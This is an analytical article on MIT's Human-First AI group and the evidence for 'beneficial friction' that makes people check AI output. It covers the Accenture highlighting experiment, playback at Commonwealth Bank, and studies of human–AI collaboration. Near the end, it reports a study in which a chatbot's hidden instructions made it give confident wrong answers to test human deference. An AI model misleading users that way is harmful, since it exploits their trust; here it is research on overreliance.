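# Renée Richardson Gosline's Human-First AI group at the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy

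## The group, its people and its partners

The Human-First AI group is a small research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that studies how people use and trust artificial intelligence when they make decisions. Renée Richardson Gosline, a senior lecturer at the MIT Sloan School of Management, leads it. She and her collaborators run behavioural experiments, some online and some inside companies. Her best-known recommendation is that companies should add small obstacles to AI-assisted work so that people stop and check the AI's output.

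The group belongs to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (IDE), a research centre at MIT Sloan. The IDE's *New MIT Sloan Initiative Targets the Digital Economy* (2013) gave the centre's founding purpose as the study of the economic, social and business consequences of digitisation. The IDE now has eight research groups, on subjects from online labour markets to privacy, and calls itself MIT Sloan's largest corporate-sponsored research initiative in its *About Our Corporate Partnerships*. Human-First AI is one of the smaller groups. The programme in the IDE's *2026 Annual Conference* (2026) lists two speakers for it and six for the Applied AI group. Some of the Applied AI speakers also study trust in AI.

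Human-First AI was originally called "The Human/AI Interface". David Verrill, then the IDE's executive director, announced it in *New IDE Research to Focus on AI Privacy, Bias, Inequality, and Trust* as one of two new IDE groups on the future of AI. The announcement is undated, but the launch was probably in early 2021, because Verrill wrote of the pandemic as current and placed the signing of a proposal for the United Nations' 75th anniversary, which fell in 2020, in "late last year". The web address of the group's page still contains the words "human-ai-interface". Stern Strategy Group, the agency that books Gosline's talks, refers to a "Human-AI Integration Pillar", which is apparently the same group.

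The group's aims have changed less than its name. According to its page, the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Human-First AI*, the group aims to learn when people trust algorithms, how to prevent bias in algorithms, how people and algorithms can learn from each other, and how the right balance between the two varies by task. Much of this repeats Verrill's announcement almost word for word. Verrill introduced the group in the context of worries about inequality and about who controls technology, whereas the current page also presents human-centred AI as a "true strategic advantage" for companies. The page does not mention friction, the idea that made the group known, but the brochure that the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2025) wrote for prospective corporate members describes it as the focus of Gosline's expertise.

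### Gosline and her collaborators

Gosline came to AI from marketing. She holds a doctorate in business administration and marketing from Harvard Business School and a master's degree in sociology from Harvard, according to her profile at the consulting firm Analysis Group. Before her academic career, she worked at the advertising agency Leo Burnett and the drinks and luxury company LVMH Moët Hennessy. In earlier research, which her MIT Sloan page lists alongside her AI work, she studied how consumers decide whether a product is "real" or "fake". She also studied placebo effects, in which a belief about a product changes how well its user performs. With Sachin Banker and Jeffrey Lee, she reported in 2020 that branding an experience for high performance can instead make people perform worse.

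Her later work on AI keeps much of this. To learn how a brand affects people, a researcher can hold the product constant and change the label. The same design works for a piece of text, labeled either "a human expert wrote this" or "ChatGPT wrote this". Sociology and marketing also help explain why the group studies the person using the system and mostly takes the system as given.

Gosline's recurring collaborators include Heather Yang and Yunhao Zhang. Yang completed her doctorate at MIT Sloan in 2021 and then became an assistant professor at Bocconi University in Milan. She and Gosline studied what kind of person prefers an algorithm's advice to a human's in *Cognitive style impacts preference for advice seeking from AI* (2019). Zhang wrote two working papers with Gosline, one on when people abandon an AI after seeing it make a mistake, and the other on how people judge creative content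 by ChatGPT, by human experts, and by the two together.

Zezhen (Dawn) He joined the IDE as a postdoctoral researcher in 2025, after a doctorate in operations management at the University of Rochester. In *Q&A* (Krass, 2025), she described a laboratory experiment on whether people treat AI recommendations differently when a decision affects someone else, as a doctor's does, than when it affects only themselves. She had also built methods for explaining why an AI model gives two loan applicants different answers. At the 2026 conference she presented preliminary work on whether people follow an AI more readily when it tends to agree with them.

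### What the partners give and get

Corporate membership in the IDE costs $50,000 a year, for a term of three or five years. The brochure lists four benefits: access to findings before their public release, the chance to explore sponsored research, possible speaking slots for executives, and an association with the MIT brand. A few companies are Founding Members. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Corporate Membership*, this tier includes a direct relationship with lead faculty.

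The first of these was the consulting firm Accenture, which announced a five-year commitment that included joint research projects and a hand in the IDE's "research and technology roadmap" (Accenture, 2015). The partnership outlasted that term and led to the group's best-known experiment, reported in *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* (Chakraborty, Connolly and colleagues, 2024). Accenture's innovation centre in Dublin, the Dock, developed the tool used in the experiment, which highlights likely errors and omissions in AI-written text. The participants were Accenture staff, 140 research professionals according to Fortune (2024). Gosline, Zhang and Haiwen Li, a doctoral student at MIT Sloan, wrote up the results with four co-authors, including Arnab Chakraborty, Accenture's chief responsible AI officer, and Paul Daugherty, who had welcomed the partnership in 2015 as Accenture's chief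 technology officer.

In their article for MIT Sloan Management Review, the researchers say they told participants that the highlighting came from a hypothetical product that Accenture might develop. They produced the highlighting for the experiment with a mixture of algorithms and human work. The experiment therefore tested how people respond to good highlighting, but it could not show that software alone can produce highlighting that good.

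The second partner is Commonwealth Bank of Australia, an IDE member organisation, which announced a research collaboration with the IDE in July 2025. It covers two projects, one on how organisations manage risks from AI and the other on how to keep employees from relying on AI too much or too little. The bank's behavioural science team leads both, working with Gosline and with Neil Thompson, who heads the IDE's group on AI and quantum computing. The bank said it wanted better risk and productivity strategies, stronger "AI advocacy", and a position as a trusted leader on AI in financial services. By April 2026 Gosline's team had run field experiments there, with Accenture also involved. More than 1,200 employees attended her talk on the findings, according to Commonwealth Bank's *Research presentation at CommBank highlights the value of “beneficial friction”* (2026).

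In return, researchers get access to the companies. Frank Nagle, who joined the IDE at the same time as Dawn He, told Krass that its company partnerships attracted him because companies are "where the data is". This access is a serious advantage for research on this subject. A volunteer in an online study has little reason to care whether an AI-written summary is accurate, while a professional whose job is writing such summaries brings skill and habits to the task. Those habits would be very hard to study without an employer's cooperation.

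Both partner companies have a stake in the group's findings. They have already committed themselves to AI, and Accenture advises other firms on it. The most convenient finding for them would be that a cheap adjustment makes AI safer to use without slowing anyone down, which is close to what the group reports. Gosline has an interest too. She is writing a book called *In Praise of Friction*, and Stern Strategy Group offers her for paid talks and consulting, including a talk on when friction helps and when it harms.

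None of this is evidence that anyone distorted a result. The Accenture experiment assigned people to its conditions at random, so a sponsor's hopes could not easily create a difference between the groups. The researchers also published some unwelcome findings, including that the heaviest version of the highlighting slowed people down a lot. The partners are more likely to influence which questions the researchers ask. Every participant in the Accenture experiment received text from ChatGPT rather than writing a summary unaided, so the results don't show whether a company's staff would have done better without the AI. Employees who know that their employer may build the tool they are testing also have some reason to use it diligently. Much of the evidence reaches the public through a management magazine, a report for IDE members and the bank's newsroom, which give far less detail than a full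 research paper would.

### The basic terms, in one example

Suppose an employee asks a chatbot to draft a report on a supplier. The draft reads well, but it gets last year's revenue wrong and leaves out a pending lawsuit.

If she skims it, finds it fluent and moves on, she is using what the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1, or fast, intuitive thinking. If she opens the supplier's accounts and compares the figures, she is using System 2, or slow, deliberate thinking. Writing and editing used to require System 2 thinking for hours at a time. In *To help improve the accuracy of generative AI, add speed bumps*, Gosline told Stackpole she was concerned that AI tools turn writing and editing into System 1 work, so errors slip through.

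Even if the employee does rewrite the draft, she may still be influenced by anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. She will probably keep the draft's structure and many of its sentences, and she may never think of the lawsuit because nothing in the draft suggests it.

Anchoring is easy to mismeasure. In the Accenture experiment, participants' final texts were 60% to 80% identical to the AI's, by a software measure of similarity. According to the 2026 conference report, the IDE's associate director, Albert Scerbo, told members that people "anchor to AI recommendations 60% to 80% of the time". He appears to be using the same figure, but to describe how often people defer to AI rather than how much of its text they keep. An employee who did her job by keeping three quarters of a sound draft, correcting the revenue and adding the lawsuit would still score high on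 similarity.

Overreliance is accepting AI output when it is wrong, or without the checking that the task calls for. The employee overrelies if she sends her manager the wrong revenue figure, or if the figure is right but she never checked it. Underreliance is refusing help that would have been useful, as when she throws the draft away and spends a day rewriting pages that were mostly correct. Dawn He told Krass that she was looking for a balance between the two. A remedy for one can easily worsen the other, because an employee who learns to distrust every sentence will also discard the good ones.

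Gosline told Stackpole that for generative AI, putting a human in the loop is "not enough". The human in the loop is the person who reviews or decides before AI output takes effect, and many companies treat having one as their main safeguard. But an employee who must approve every AI-drafted report before it goes out can satisfy the rule by skimming the report and clicking "approve".

Friction is anything in a process that slows a person down or demands effort before the next step. A five-minute login to the accounts database is friction, and it makes the employee less likely to check the revenue. Requiring her to type out her reasons for trusting the figure before she can approve the report is also friction, but it may make her more likely to check. MIT Sloan's *What is beneficial friction?* defines beneficial friction as speed bumps that a company adds on purpose to promote more responsible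 and successful use of AI. Gosline contrasts it with bad friction, which reduces a person's control over a choice, as when a subscription is easy to start but hard to cancel.

Accenture's highlighting doesn't quite fit the term. An orange mark over the revenue figure adds effort by interrupting the employee's reading, but it also saves her a search by showing where the error probably is. If she then corrects the figure, it may be because the interruption made her think, or simply because the mark showed her where to look.

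## The case for deliberate friction and the case against it

### Gosline's argument

Gosline first made her argument about customers. In *Why AI Customer Journeys Need More Friction*, a Harvard Business Review article, Gosline (2022) wrote that marketers had come to treat friction as another word for "pain point" and that companies were turning to AI to remove it. She had already attacked this "frictionless fever" at the South by Southwest (SXSW) festival on 17 March 2022, the date given in SXSW's *In Praise of Friction* (2022).

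Gosline reasons that tired or overloaded people gladly hand decisions over, and that designers make this easy by building for System 1. This does little harm if the system that takes over is reliable. At SXSW, she argued that AI often isn't, because it learns from historical data and so carries old discrimination forward. People tend to assume that it is neutral anyway. The blogger paradoxig, in *AI and Frictionless Fever. Human Tech?*, reports her warning of a "perfect storm" in which AI bias meets human bias. Her argument also applies to unbiased systems if they are sometimes wrong in ways their users can't easily see, and she now applies it largely to errors in AI-written text.

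She also thinks AI blurs responsibility. In an experiment she described at SXSW, participants judged a man called Jerry, who made the same decision either alone, after asking another person, or after getting input from an algorithm. Participants held him less accountable when he had used the algorithm.

She bases her remedy on a comparison with physics, where friction is neither good nor bad. At a 2022 conference, she pointed out that nothing can accelerate without friction (Columbia Business School, *Renne Richardson Gosline talk at BRITE '22 conference*). In her keynote at the IDE's 2024 annual conference, she said a runner would slide all over the place without friction but can speed up and change direction with it, according to Irving Wladawsky-Berger's blog. She used the runner example again in Sydney, at a business forum announced for 11 and 12 November 2025 (World Business Forum Sydney,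 2025).

The comparison is limited because grip has almost no drawback for a runner, whereas a review step takes time whenever it appears. It shows that some friction is necessary, but not how much. Gosline calls the right amount the "Goldilocks zone" and looks for it by experiment, according to *In praise of friction*, UNSW BusinessThink's account of the Sydney conversation.

Gosline separates good friction from bad by asking whether it adds to a person's agency or takes away from it. Good friction gives people a chance to understand and improve a choice. She compares bad friction to a lobster trap. Her example, as MIT Sloan Executive Education summarises it, is WhatsApp, which became almost impossible to use for people who refused its new terms.

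This works well for customers, whose interests can conflict with the company's, but it is less clear that it works for employees. A compulsory prompt limits an employee's freedom to work as she likes in order to improve her judgement of the text in front of her. Whether that adds to her agency depends on whether agency means freedom or judgement. MIT Sloan's definition of beneficial friction doesn't mention agency.

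Gosline's phrase "acts of inconvenience" has changed in meaning too. In the 2022 article, she used it to advise companies to ask customers for real consent instead of relying on default cookie acceptance, and to build in points where people see an algorithm's assumptions and error rates. At SXSW she also applied it to individuals, who might get up and do a job themselves instead of leaving it to a surveillance tool. By her July 2026 talk at Commonwealth Bank, she was using it mostly for a personal habit that protects curiosity and critical thinking.

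That seems to conflict with her claim in Sydney that "you can't rely on individuals" to guard against these biases. She said that people's accounts of their behaviour are often far from what they do, and that people often don't notice when friction has improved their work. So she wants friction "baked into the design", just before or just after the AI's output appears. A second AI could provide it by flagging possible errors in the first one's work. The two positions are compatible if the main safeguard is design and personal habits are an extra. But she also told the Sydney audience that people get used to friction and stop noticing it, so a company would have to keep changing it.

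Gosline's book *In Praise of Friction* is years late. SXSW listed it in 2022 as an MIT Press title for that year, but MIT Sloan still describes it as forthcoming, and it had apparently not been published by December 2026. So far she has made her case for friction only in short articles, talks and interviews, which may be why she has left some serious objections unanswered.

### A friction audit, worked through

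The friction audit is a procedure for applying this argument. According to the 2022 article, as quoted by Wladawsky-Berger, companies should first ask whether AI should do the task and whether it can. They should then find where people interact with AI, look for possible harm at each point, consider what adding or removing friction would change, and test the result with experiments.

The table below is an invented illustration, for a bank that uses AI to recommend whether to approve personal loans.

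| Touchpoint | Possible harm | Change in friction | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant enters details | She agrees to data sharing without noticing | Remove: fill in what the bank already knows. Add: an explicit yes or no on data sharing | Share who finish the form; share who can later say what they agreed to |
| AI scores the application | The score is unreliable for people with little credit history | Add: send uncertain scores to a senior officer | Accuracy for these applicants, compared with a full manual review |
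| Loan officer sees the recommendation | He approves it unread | Add: he must name the fact that best supports it | Wrong recommendations caught, right ones overturned, minutes per case |
| Applicant receives a refusal | She can't find out how to contest it | Remove: a single button that requests a human review | Number of appeals, share that succeed, days to an answer |

In the loan officer example, the bank could assign applications at random to the old screen or the new one, and mix in closed cases for which it already knows the right answer. Suppose each screen gets 1,000 of these closed cases, 50 of which the AI gets wrong. With the old screen, officers catch 10 of the errors and wrongly overturn 5 good recommendations, which leaves 45 mistakes. With the new screen, they catch 20 errors but overturn 20 good recommendations, which leaves 50. The friction doubles the number of errors caught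 but makes the bank's decisions worse overall, which auditors would miss if they counted only caught errors.

### Convenience and the cost of imposed steps

Gosline agrees that convenience is often a benefit. Her 2022 article names healthcare, voter registration and tax codes as systems that would be better with less friction. The harder objection is that a check takes time on every piece of work, including work that was fine. If 5 in 100 AI drafts contain a serious error, and a compulsory ten-minute check catches half of those errors, a company spends 400 minutes per error caught. That is reasonable for a court filing but far too long for the notes from a team meeting.

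An imposed procedure can also make the work itself worse. *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 388 employees of the retailer Gap, who worked in pairs. Each pair had 30 minutes to write a one-page plan for using AI in their part of the business. Half the pairs could use Microsoft's Copilot however they liked. The other half had to meet by video, talk the plan through, and then have Copilot write the first draft from a transcript of their conversation. Each group had 97 pairs. In the group free to use Copilot as they liked, 93 pairs produced a document, compared with 71 in the group assigned the procedure. The completed documents averaged 15.6 points out of 22 without the procedure and 10.7 with it.

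The comparison has problems. All the pairs given the procedure worked in the afternoon, and all the others worked in the morning. The researchers calculate that normal daily variation in performance is far too small to explain the gap, but they can't rule out another difference between the sessions, such as worse technical trouble in the afternoon. The AI model that graded the documents was biased towards long ones, and adjusting for length shrinks the difference from 5.0 points to 3.3. Of the 62 pairs whose behaviour the researchers could classify, 23 never managed to meet online. But even the pairs who followed the procedure as intended scored well below those left alone, so failed video calls probably don't explain the whole gap.

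The trial is weaker evidence against Gosline than it first appears, because nothing in the procedure prompted anyone to check anything. The procedure had Copilot write the first draft, which invites the anchoring she warns about, and the graders scored ideas and planning rather than factual errors. The trial does show that a step that sounds sensible can stop a quarter of the teams from finishing. Participants' ratings would not have revealed this, because both groups described the experience similarly. This supports Gosline's view that companies should measure behaviour instead of asking people how it went.

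In response to the objection that friction slows people down, Gosline told the Sydney audience that well-placed friction improved accuracy at Accenture without meaningfully lengthening the task. For shopping, *Can Friction Improve Your Customers’ Experiences?* (2024) argues that customers who slow down and choose better are more satisfied and more loyal in the long run. Employers can't count on the same effect, because employees can't go elsewhere as easily as customers can.

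### When the AI is the better judge

The most serious objection comes from experiments by Alex Moehring, who took his doctorate at MIT Sloan and is now at the Wharton School. He was a fellow of the IDE when he described them to Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*. In one experiment, more than 225 radiologists assessed chest X-rays with help from an AI that was more accurate than about three-quarters of them. On average, the help did not improve their accuracy. They did better when the AI was confident and worse when it was uncertain.

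The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its assessment as independent evidence, although it came from the same X-ray they were reading, so they counted some of the evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this second mistake. In the theory, the overlap between what the person and the AI know helps determine whether adding the person improves or impairs the result. For the X-rays, Moehring and his co-authors concluded that unless someone can correct these mistakes, a hospital should give each case to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted that conclusion in *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023).

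Moehring's later work tests such a division of labour directly. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people online to judge whether statements were true or false. Participants could search the web, and they saw an estimate from GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers used a first stage, with about 1,500 people, to predict how well different arrangements would work, then tested those predictions in a second stage with about 2,000. In an August 2026 version of the paper, they also estimated the results with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, assuming people would respond to its estimates as they had to GPT-4o's.

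| Who decides | Correct, GPT-4o (2024 experiment) | Correct, GPT-5.6 Sol with web search (predicted) |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 68.9% | n/a |
| People who see the AI's estimate for every statement | 72.3% | 83.0% |
| The AI alone | 73.3% | 86.4% |
| The AI where it is confident, people with its estimate elsewhere | 74.9% | 86.7% |

With the newer model, having a person decide every case would lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points compared with leaving people out. People would still be worth consulting on about 14% of statements, but they would add almost nothing there. The newer model may also be more accurate than it appears, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers examined came from wrong or ambiguous answers in the database.

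A person with good evidence and good advice can still go wrong. Suppose true and false statements are equally common, the AI estimates a 95% chance that a statement is true, and a participant estimates only 10% from their own search. The AI's odds are 19 to 1 in favour, and the participant's are 9 to 1 against. If the two estimates are independent, the correct way to combine them is to multiply the odds, which gives 19 to 9 in favour, or a 68% chance.

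The researchers model mistakes as exponents on these odds, where an exponent of 1 is correct. They estimate that the fact-checkers overrated themselves, with an exponent of 1.6 on their own odds and 0.8 on the AI's. The participant's combined odds are therefore 19^0.8 divided by 9^1.6, or about 0.31, so she reports a 24% chance and overrules an AI that she should have followed. The radiologists underrated the AI, with exponents of 0.26 on its odds and 0.87 on their own, which also gives 24% in this example.

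This is a problem for some of Gosline's advice. MIT Sloan cites her view that people should form their own opinion before asking a chatbot for one. That protects against anchoring, but it could easily make people who already overrate their own evidence more prone to that tendency.

Gosline does not seem to have replied to Moehring's work, but she has an argument that doesn't depend on accuracy. At SXSW she said that AI should not make life-or-death decisions, and her experiment with Jerry suggests that responsibility gets harder to assign once an algorithm is involved. Agarwal and colleagues accept that society may want people to make some final decisions, and work out the best arrangement for that case too.

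The objection is also weaker for writing than for loans or X-rays. Unlike a true-or-false judgement, a chatbot's draft of a supplier report has no right answer and no probability that shows when not to intervene. Moehring told Krass that he lacks a benchmark for whether people use generative AI well. Farach and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) of 106 experiments, in which people combined with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, except when creating content.

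The fact-checking result even suggests a good use for friction. If people add most where the AI's confidence is low, a company could put speed bumps there and leave them out where confidence is high. Prompting people on every case would be much harder to defend.

### Training and incentives instead

Redesign may also be the wrong fix. An employee who skims AI drafts because her manager counts finished reports will probably skim past a warning as well. If her manager rewarded accuracy, the employee would have a reason to check the drafts, and she would often know better than any designer which figures to check. Training could teach her where AI tends to fail, and she would use that knowledge even with tools her employer's designers had not worked on. Moehring's own first suggestion to Krass was to train people to reason better about probabilities.

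Some evidence suggests that incentives change how people use AI, though it concerns originality rather than accuracy. In a trial by Nathanael Jo and Manish Raghavan, rewarding people for originality instead of quality made a group's AI-assisted work more varied without discouraging people from using the AI, according to The Commonplace's *Weekly Research Digest* (2026).

The evidence on training is thin. In a second task at Gap, 77% of employees whose trainers had taught them to treat AI as a "thought partner" got perfect scores, compared with 62% of those who had ordinary software training. But the researchers chose to compare perfect scores after seeing that most documents had reached the maximum. The difference in average scores could easily be due to chance, and more than half of the "thought partner" group submitted nothing.

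The fact-checking experiment gives reason not to expect too much from incentives. Participants still overrated their own evidence, even though they earned 35 cents for each correct answer, had a chance of another $20, and saw the right answer after every statement. The experiment had no unpaid group for comparison, so it is unclear how much worse they would have done without pay.

Gosline answers this view by claiming that individuals can't protect themselves. That is a reasonable reply to a company that sends a memo asking staff to be careful. It doesn't address incentives, because an employer that changes what it pays for has changed the system as surely as one that adds a prompt. Her strongest argument is probably about the loss of skill. She told the Sydney audience that people who stop making an effort to think lose the "mental muscle" for unfamiliar situations. The Commonplace summarises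 trials by Grace Liu and colleagues in which people who had about ten minutes of AI help then gave up sooner and did worse when working unaided. But the natural remedy is regular practice without AI, and a warning on a finished draft provides very little of that.

### Two questions of fact

Experiments can settle much of this dispute. They can test whether friction improves people's checking of AI output enough to justify the extra time and the good output they wrongly reject. They can also test whether people trust AI too much. Moehring's radiologists and fact-checkers trusted it too little, at least relative to their own judgment, and a prompt that made them more doubtful would have done harm. Gosline told the bank's employees that she sees both blind trust and blanket resistance, so the answer may well vary by task.

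## Does friction make people check AI output?

### The Accenture experiment

Most of the published evidence for beneficial friction comes from an experiment that Gosline's team ran with Accenture. The 140 research professionals each had 70 hours to write two executive summaries of company profiles, a familiar task for them, and could consult any source. For each summary, they received text from ChatGPT and the prompt behind it, and could use as much of the text as they liked.

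Purple highlighting marked text that matched the prompt and Accenture's databases or public sources, and so was probably right. Orange marked statements that might be untrue. Blue text below the draft showed details from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out. The researchers randomly assigned people to see all three colours ("full friction"), only orange and blue ("medium friction"), or no highlighting.

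People without highlighting missed 31% more errors than people with highlighting in the first summary and 10% more in the second. They detected 17% of the omissions, compared with 48% for people who saw all three colours and 54% for people who saw only orange and blue. People who saw all three colours took 43% longer on the first summary and 61% longer on the second than people without highlighting. Using only orange and blue made no statistically significant difference in time.

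Suppose a batch of drafts contains 100 errors and leaves out 100 facts. People without highlighting would notice 17 of the missing facts, and people with orange and blue highlighting would notice 54. The gain on errors is harder to calculate because the researchers' MIT Sloan Management Review article gives only the relative difference. If people with highlighting miss 20 of the 100 errors, people without it miss 26 in the first summary and 22 in the second. If people with highlighting miss 60, the others miss 79 and 66. The benefit could therefore be as small as 2 errors per 100 or as large as 19, depending on the baseline, which the researchers did not publish.

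The evidence on time is weaker than it sounds. Gosline says the friction didn't meaningfully lengthen the task, but the article gives neither the average difference for the lighter version nor its margin of error. If the three groups were roughly equal in size, each had about 47 people. If a summary takes 60 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 30, an experiment of this size would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 17 minutes. It would probably miss a difference of 10 minutes, though adding that much to every hour of work would matter a lot to most companies.

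### Slowing down or knowing where to look

The researchers wanted the highlighting to push people into System 2 thinking, but it may have helped simply by showing them where to look and, with the blue highlights, which facts were missing.

The results fit this second explanation better. The full version differed from the lighter one only in its purple marks, which added something to read without pointing to any problem. People who saw them took much longer than the control group, yet they detected 48% of omissions, slightly fewer than the 54% detected by people who saw only orange and blue. That gap may be chance, but if slowing down were what helped, the slowest group should have done best.

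The researchers planted some errors that were not highlighted, so their data could help settle this. If highlighting makes people more careful, it should help them catch more of these errors. If it only directs their attention to what is marked, they should catch the same number or fewer, because an unmarked sentence now looks safe. The article gives no separate result for the planted errors.

That result matters because any real tool will leave some errors unmarked. For example, an employee might find 4 of the 10 errors in a draft by herself. If a tool marks 5 of the 10, she corrects those 5. If she stays as alert as before, she also finds 2 of the other 5, for a total of 7. If she trusts the unmarked text and finds none, the total is 5. With a tool that marks only 3 errors, she could correct just 3, fewer than the 4 she would have found without it.

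An experiment could better isolate the effect of friction by including a group whose highlights fell on random sentences, or who had to wait before submitting. UNSW BusinessThink describes a study by Gosline, apparently this one, in which some people were given "small delays or prompts encouraging review". Those would test friction more directly, but the published article describes only highlighting.

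The follow-up survey doesn't settle the matter either. People in all three groups gave almost the same answer when asked whether they had become more aware of the types of errors to look for. Gosline told Stackpole that this suggests overconfidence, and Chakraborty (2024) writes in *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* that participants "continued to overestimate their ability" to spot errors. To show that, the researchers would have had to compare the number of errors people thought they had caught with the number they did catch. Participants also saw only one version of the draft, so they couldn't tell what difference the highlighting made. A simpler explanation is that the highlighting taught them little, as one would expect if it did the searching for them. In that case, the benefit would probably disappear once the highlighting was removed.

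Highlighting errors had no significant effect on survey respondents' trust in AI writing tools or their willingness to use them, a more encouraging result for companies.

### What the 60% to 80% figure measures

The 60% to 80% similarity between participants' final texts and ChatGPT's is a poor measure of overreliance. Suppose a 300-word draft contains four errors of five words each. An employee who checks every sentence and corrects all four errors submits a text about 93% identical to the draft, while a colleague who rewords every sentence but keeps the wrong facts gets a much lower score. Two people who summarise the same company independently will also use many of the same words. The researchers would have needed a group that wrote without a draft to measure how strongly the draft influenced people. They could also have reported whether similarity was lower with highlighting, but they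 published only the overall range.

The control group's result is better evidence of anchoring. These people had the prompt and could have compared it with the draft, yet they noticed only 17% of the things the draft left out. They may not have bothered to compare the two, but the result fits Gosline's view that people stop looking beyond a draft once they have one.

The researchers conclude that companies should take more care over the prompt, since it shapes everything that follows. Gosline told Stackpole that writing the prompt is one of the most important places to add friction. This is sensible advice, but the experiment didn't test it, because every participant received a prompt that someone else had written.

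### Playback at Commonwealth Bank

Gosline's field experiments at Commonwealth Bank come closer to testing friction alone. They used "playback", a prompt for people to say why they are following an AI recommendation before they act on it. The prompt need not include hints about where the AI is wrong, so any improvement would have to come mostly from people's own thinking. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, playbacks reduced uncritical reliance and improved accuracy without significantly increasing the time people spent.

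The experiments best suited to testing Gosline's argument have the least published detail. The conference report doesn't give the size of any effect, the number of employees, their tasks, the AI model, or the measure of uncritical reliance. Its link to the underlying research leads to the 2024 article about Accenture, which doesn't cover playback. Commonwealth Bank's account of Gosline's July 2026 talk gives no figures either.

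Playback could also fail in ways that would not show up in a summary. People may learn to type "looks right" and move on, or talk themselves into a recommendation by looking for reasons to accept it. If the prompt appears only when they follow the AI, overruling the AI takes less effort, and they may start to reject good advice. A full report would need to include how often people rejected correct recommendations with and without the prompt.

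#### Whether the AI should go first

According to the same presentation, results were often better and more accurate when AI input came first. Gosline suggests that people shift into "editor mode", which may sharpen their judgement. This finding is in tension with her advice that people form their own opinion before they ask a chatbot for one. She said in Sydney that once people have seen the AI's version, "you can't un-ring the bell".

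Anchoring could explain the finding. Suppose an AI is right in 85 of 100 cases. People who see its answer first keep 83 of the right answers and correct 3 of the 15 wrong ones, so they end with 86 correct. People who commit to their own answer first are more likely to stick with it, so they end up right in 75 of the 85 cases and 6 of the other 15, for a total of 81. People who see the AI's answer first get more right overall but catch half as many of its errors. To show that an editor mode exists, Gosline would need to report accuracy separately for the cases in which the AI was wrong.

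Her advice may still protect against the loss of skill she warns about, since a habit can preserve a skill even while making today's work slightly worse. A bank that wants accurate decisions this week could reasonably show staff the AI's answer first, but ask trainees to reach their own answer before seeing it.

#### Getting used to friction

Gosline's claim that people soon stop noticing friction is plausible, but her published experiments barely test it. At Accenture, people wrote only two summaries within three days. The advantage of highlighting on errors shrank from 31% in the first summary to 10% in the second, as it would if people had begun to ignore the marks. But the extra time that full highlighting took grew from 43% to 61%, which suggests that they were still paying attention. These changes may also have come from differences between the two profiles. To test the claim properly,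 researchers would have to follow the same employees for months.

If she is right, short experiments overstate the lasting benefit of any fixed prompt or highlight. Companies could keep changing the friction, as she recommends, but employees would have to keep learning new procedures, and nobody has measured that burden.

### Tests by other researchers

Researchers in human-computer interaction study similar design features, called "cognitive forcing functions", which make users reason before they accept AI advice. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, which use checklists and pauses to interrupt hasty judgement. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested them on AI-assisted writing in an online experiment with 214 people in July and August 2025.

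Each person reviewed five pieces of work by GPT-4o, including an analysis of product reviews and a tidied-up set of council minutes. Each draft came with the AI's plan for the work. Three of the plans contained a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had to identify an assumption behind at least one step of the plan. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

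People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work least often, and people who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the control group. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions prompt reduced overreliance, but the results only show that it did better than the what-if question. As in the Gap trial, people's ratings poorly reflected what worked. They rated the combined prompts as more helpful than either prompt alone, but combining them brought no further improvement.

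A second analysis in the paper, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, people who got the assumptions prompt had less than half the control group's odds of judging the work correctly (an odds ratio of 0.45). But this analysis also reverses the ranking of all four groups, and it shows people judging flawed work more accurately than sound work, the opposite of the raw results. The most likely explanation is that the researchers coded correct answers as wrong and wrong answers as correct. If so, the prompt more than halved the odds of a wrong judgement, which would be some of the best evidence for friction so far. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment is weak evidence for the assumptions prompt and a reason to doubt that adding more prompts makes people think more.

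Like Accenture's, this experiment doesn't separate the effect of making people stop from the effect of giving them information. The prompt that did best was a multiple-choice question that GPT-4o had written for each step of the plan, with a likely assumption and a wrong alternative, so it also gave people information about the plan. The what-if question came from a fixed template and gave them less.

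#### Cognitive surrender

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave studied how people behave when nothing prompts them to check an AI's answers. They call adopting an answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender." Across three experiments, they gave 1,372 people puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

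Participants could consult a chatbot built on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on some puzzles and the tempting wrong one on others, with a confident explanation either way. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. People with access to it got 71.0% right when it was correct and 31.5% when it was wrong. They consulted it on just over half the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its wrong answers about 80% of the time. They were also more confident than people without it (77% versus 65%), although about half of its answers were wrong.

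The 80% figure overstates how much thinking people gave up. The chatbot's wrong answers were ones that many people reach unaided, so some participants would have made the same mistake anyway. Others may have thought about the explanation and found it convincing. Shaw and Nave count both groups as surrendering. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. It also isn't foolish to trust a source that is normally reliable, and people had little reason to expect a chatbot to fail so often on short puzzles.

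Their second experiment casts doubt on the idea that people only need to slow down. Some participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and others had no limit. Time pressure lowered accuracy overall, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72.3%) as without it (74.6%). This doesn't refute Gosline, because participants with unlimited time didn't have to pause, but it suggests that a pause would need to give people something specific to do.

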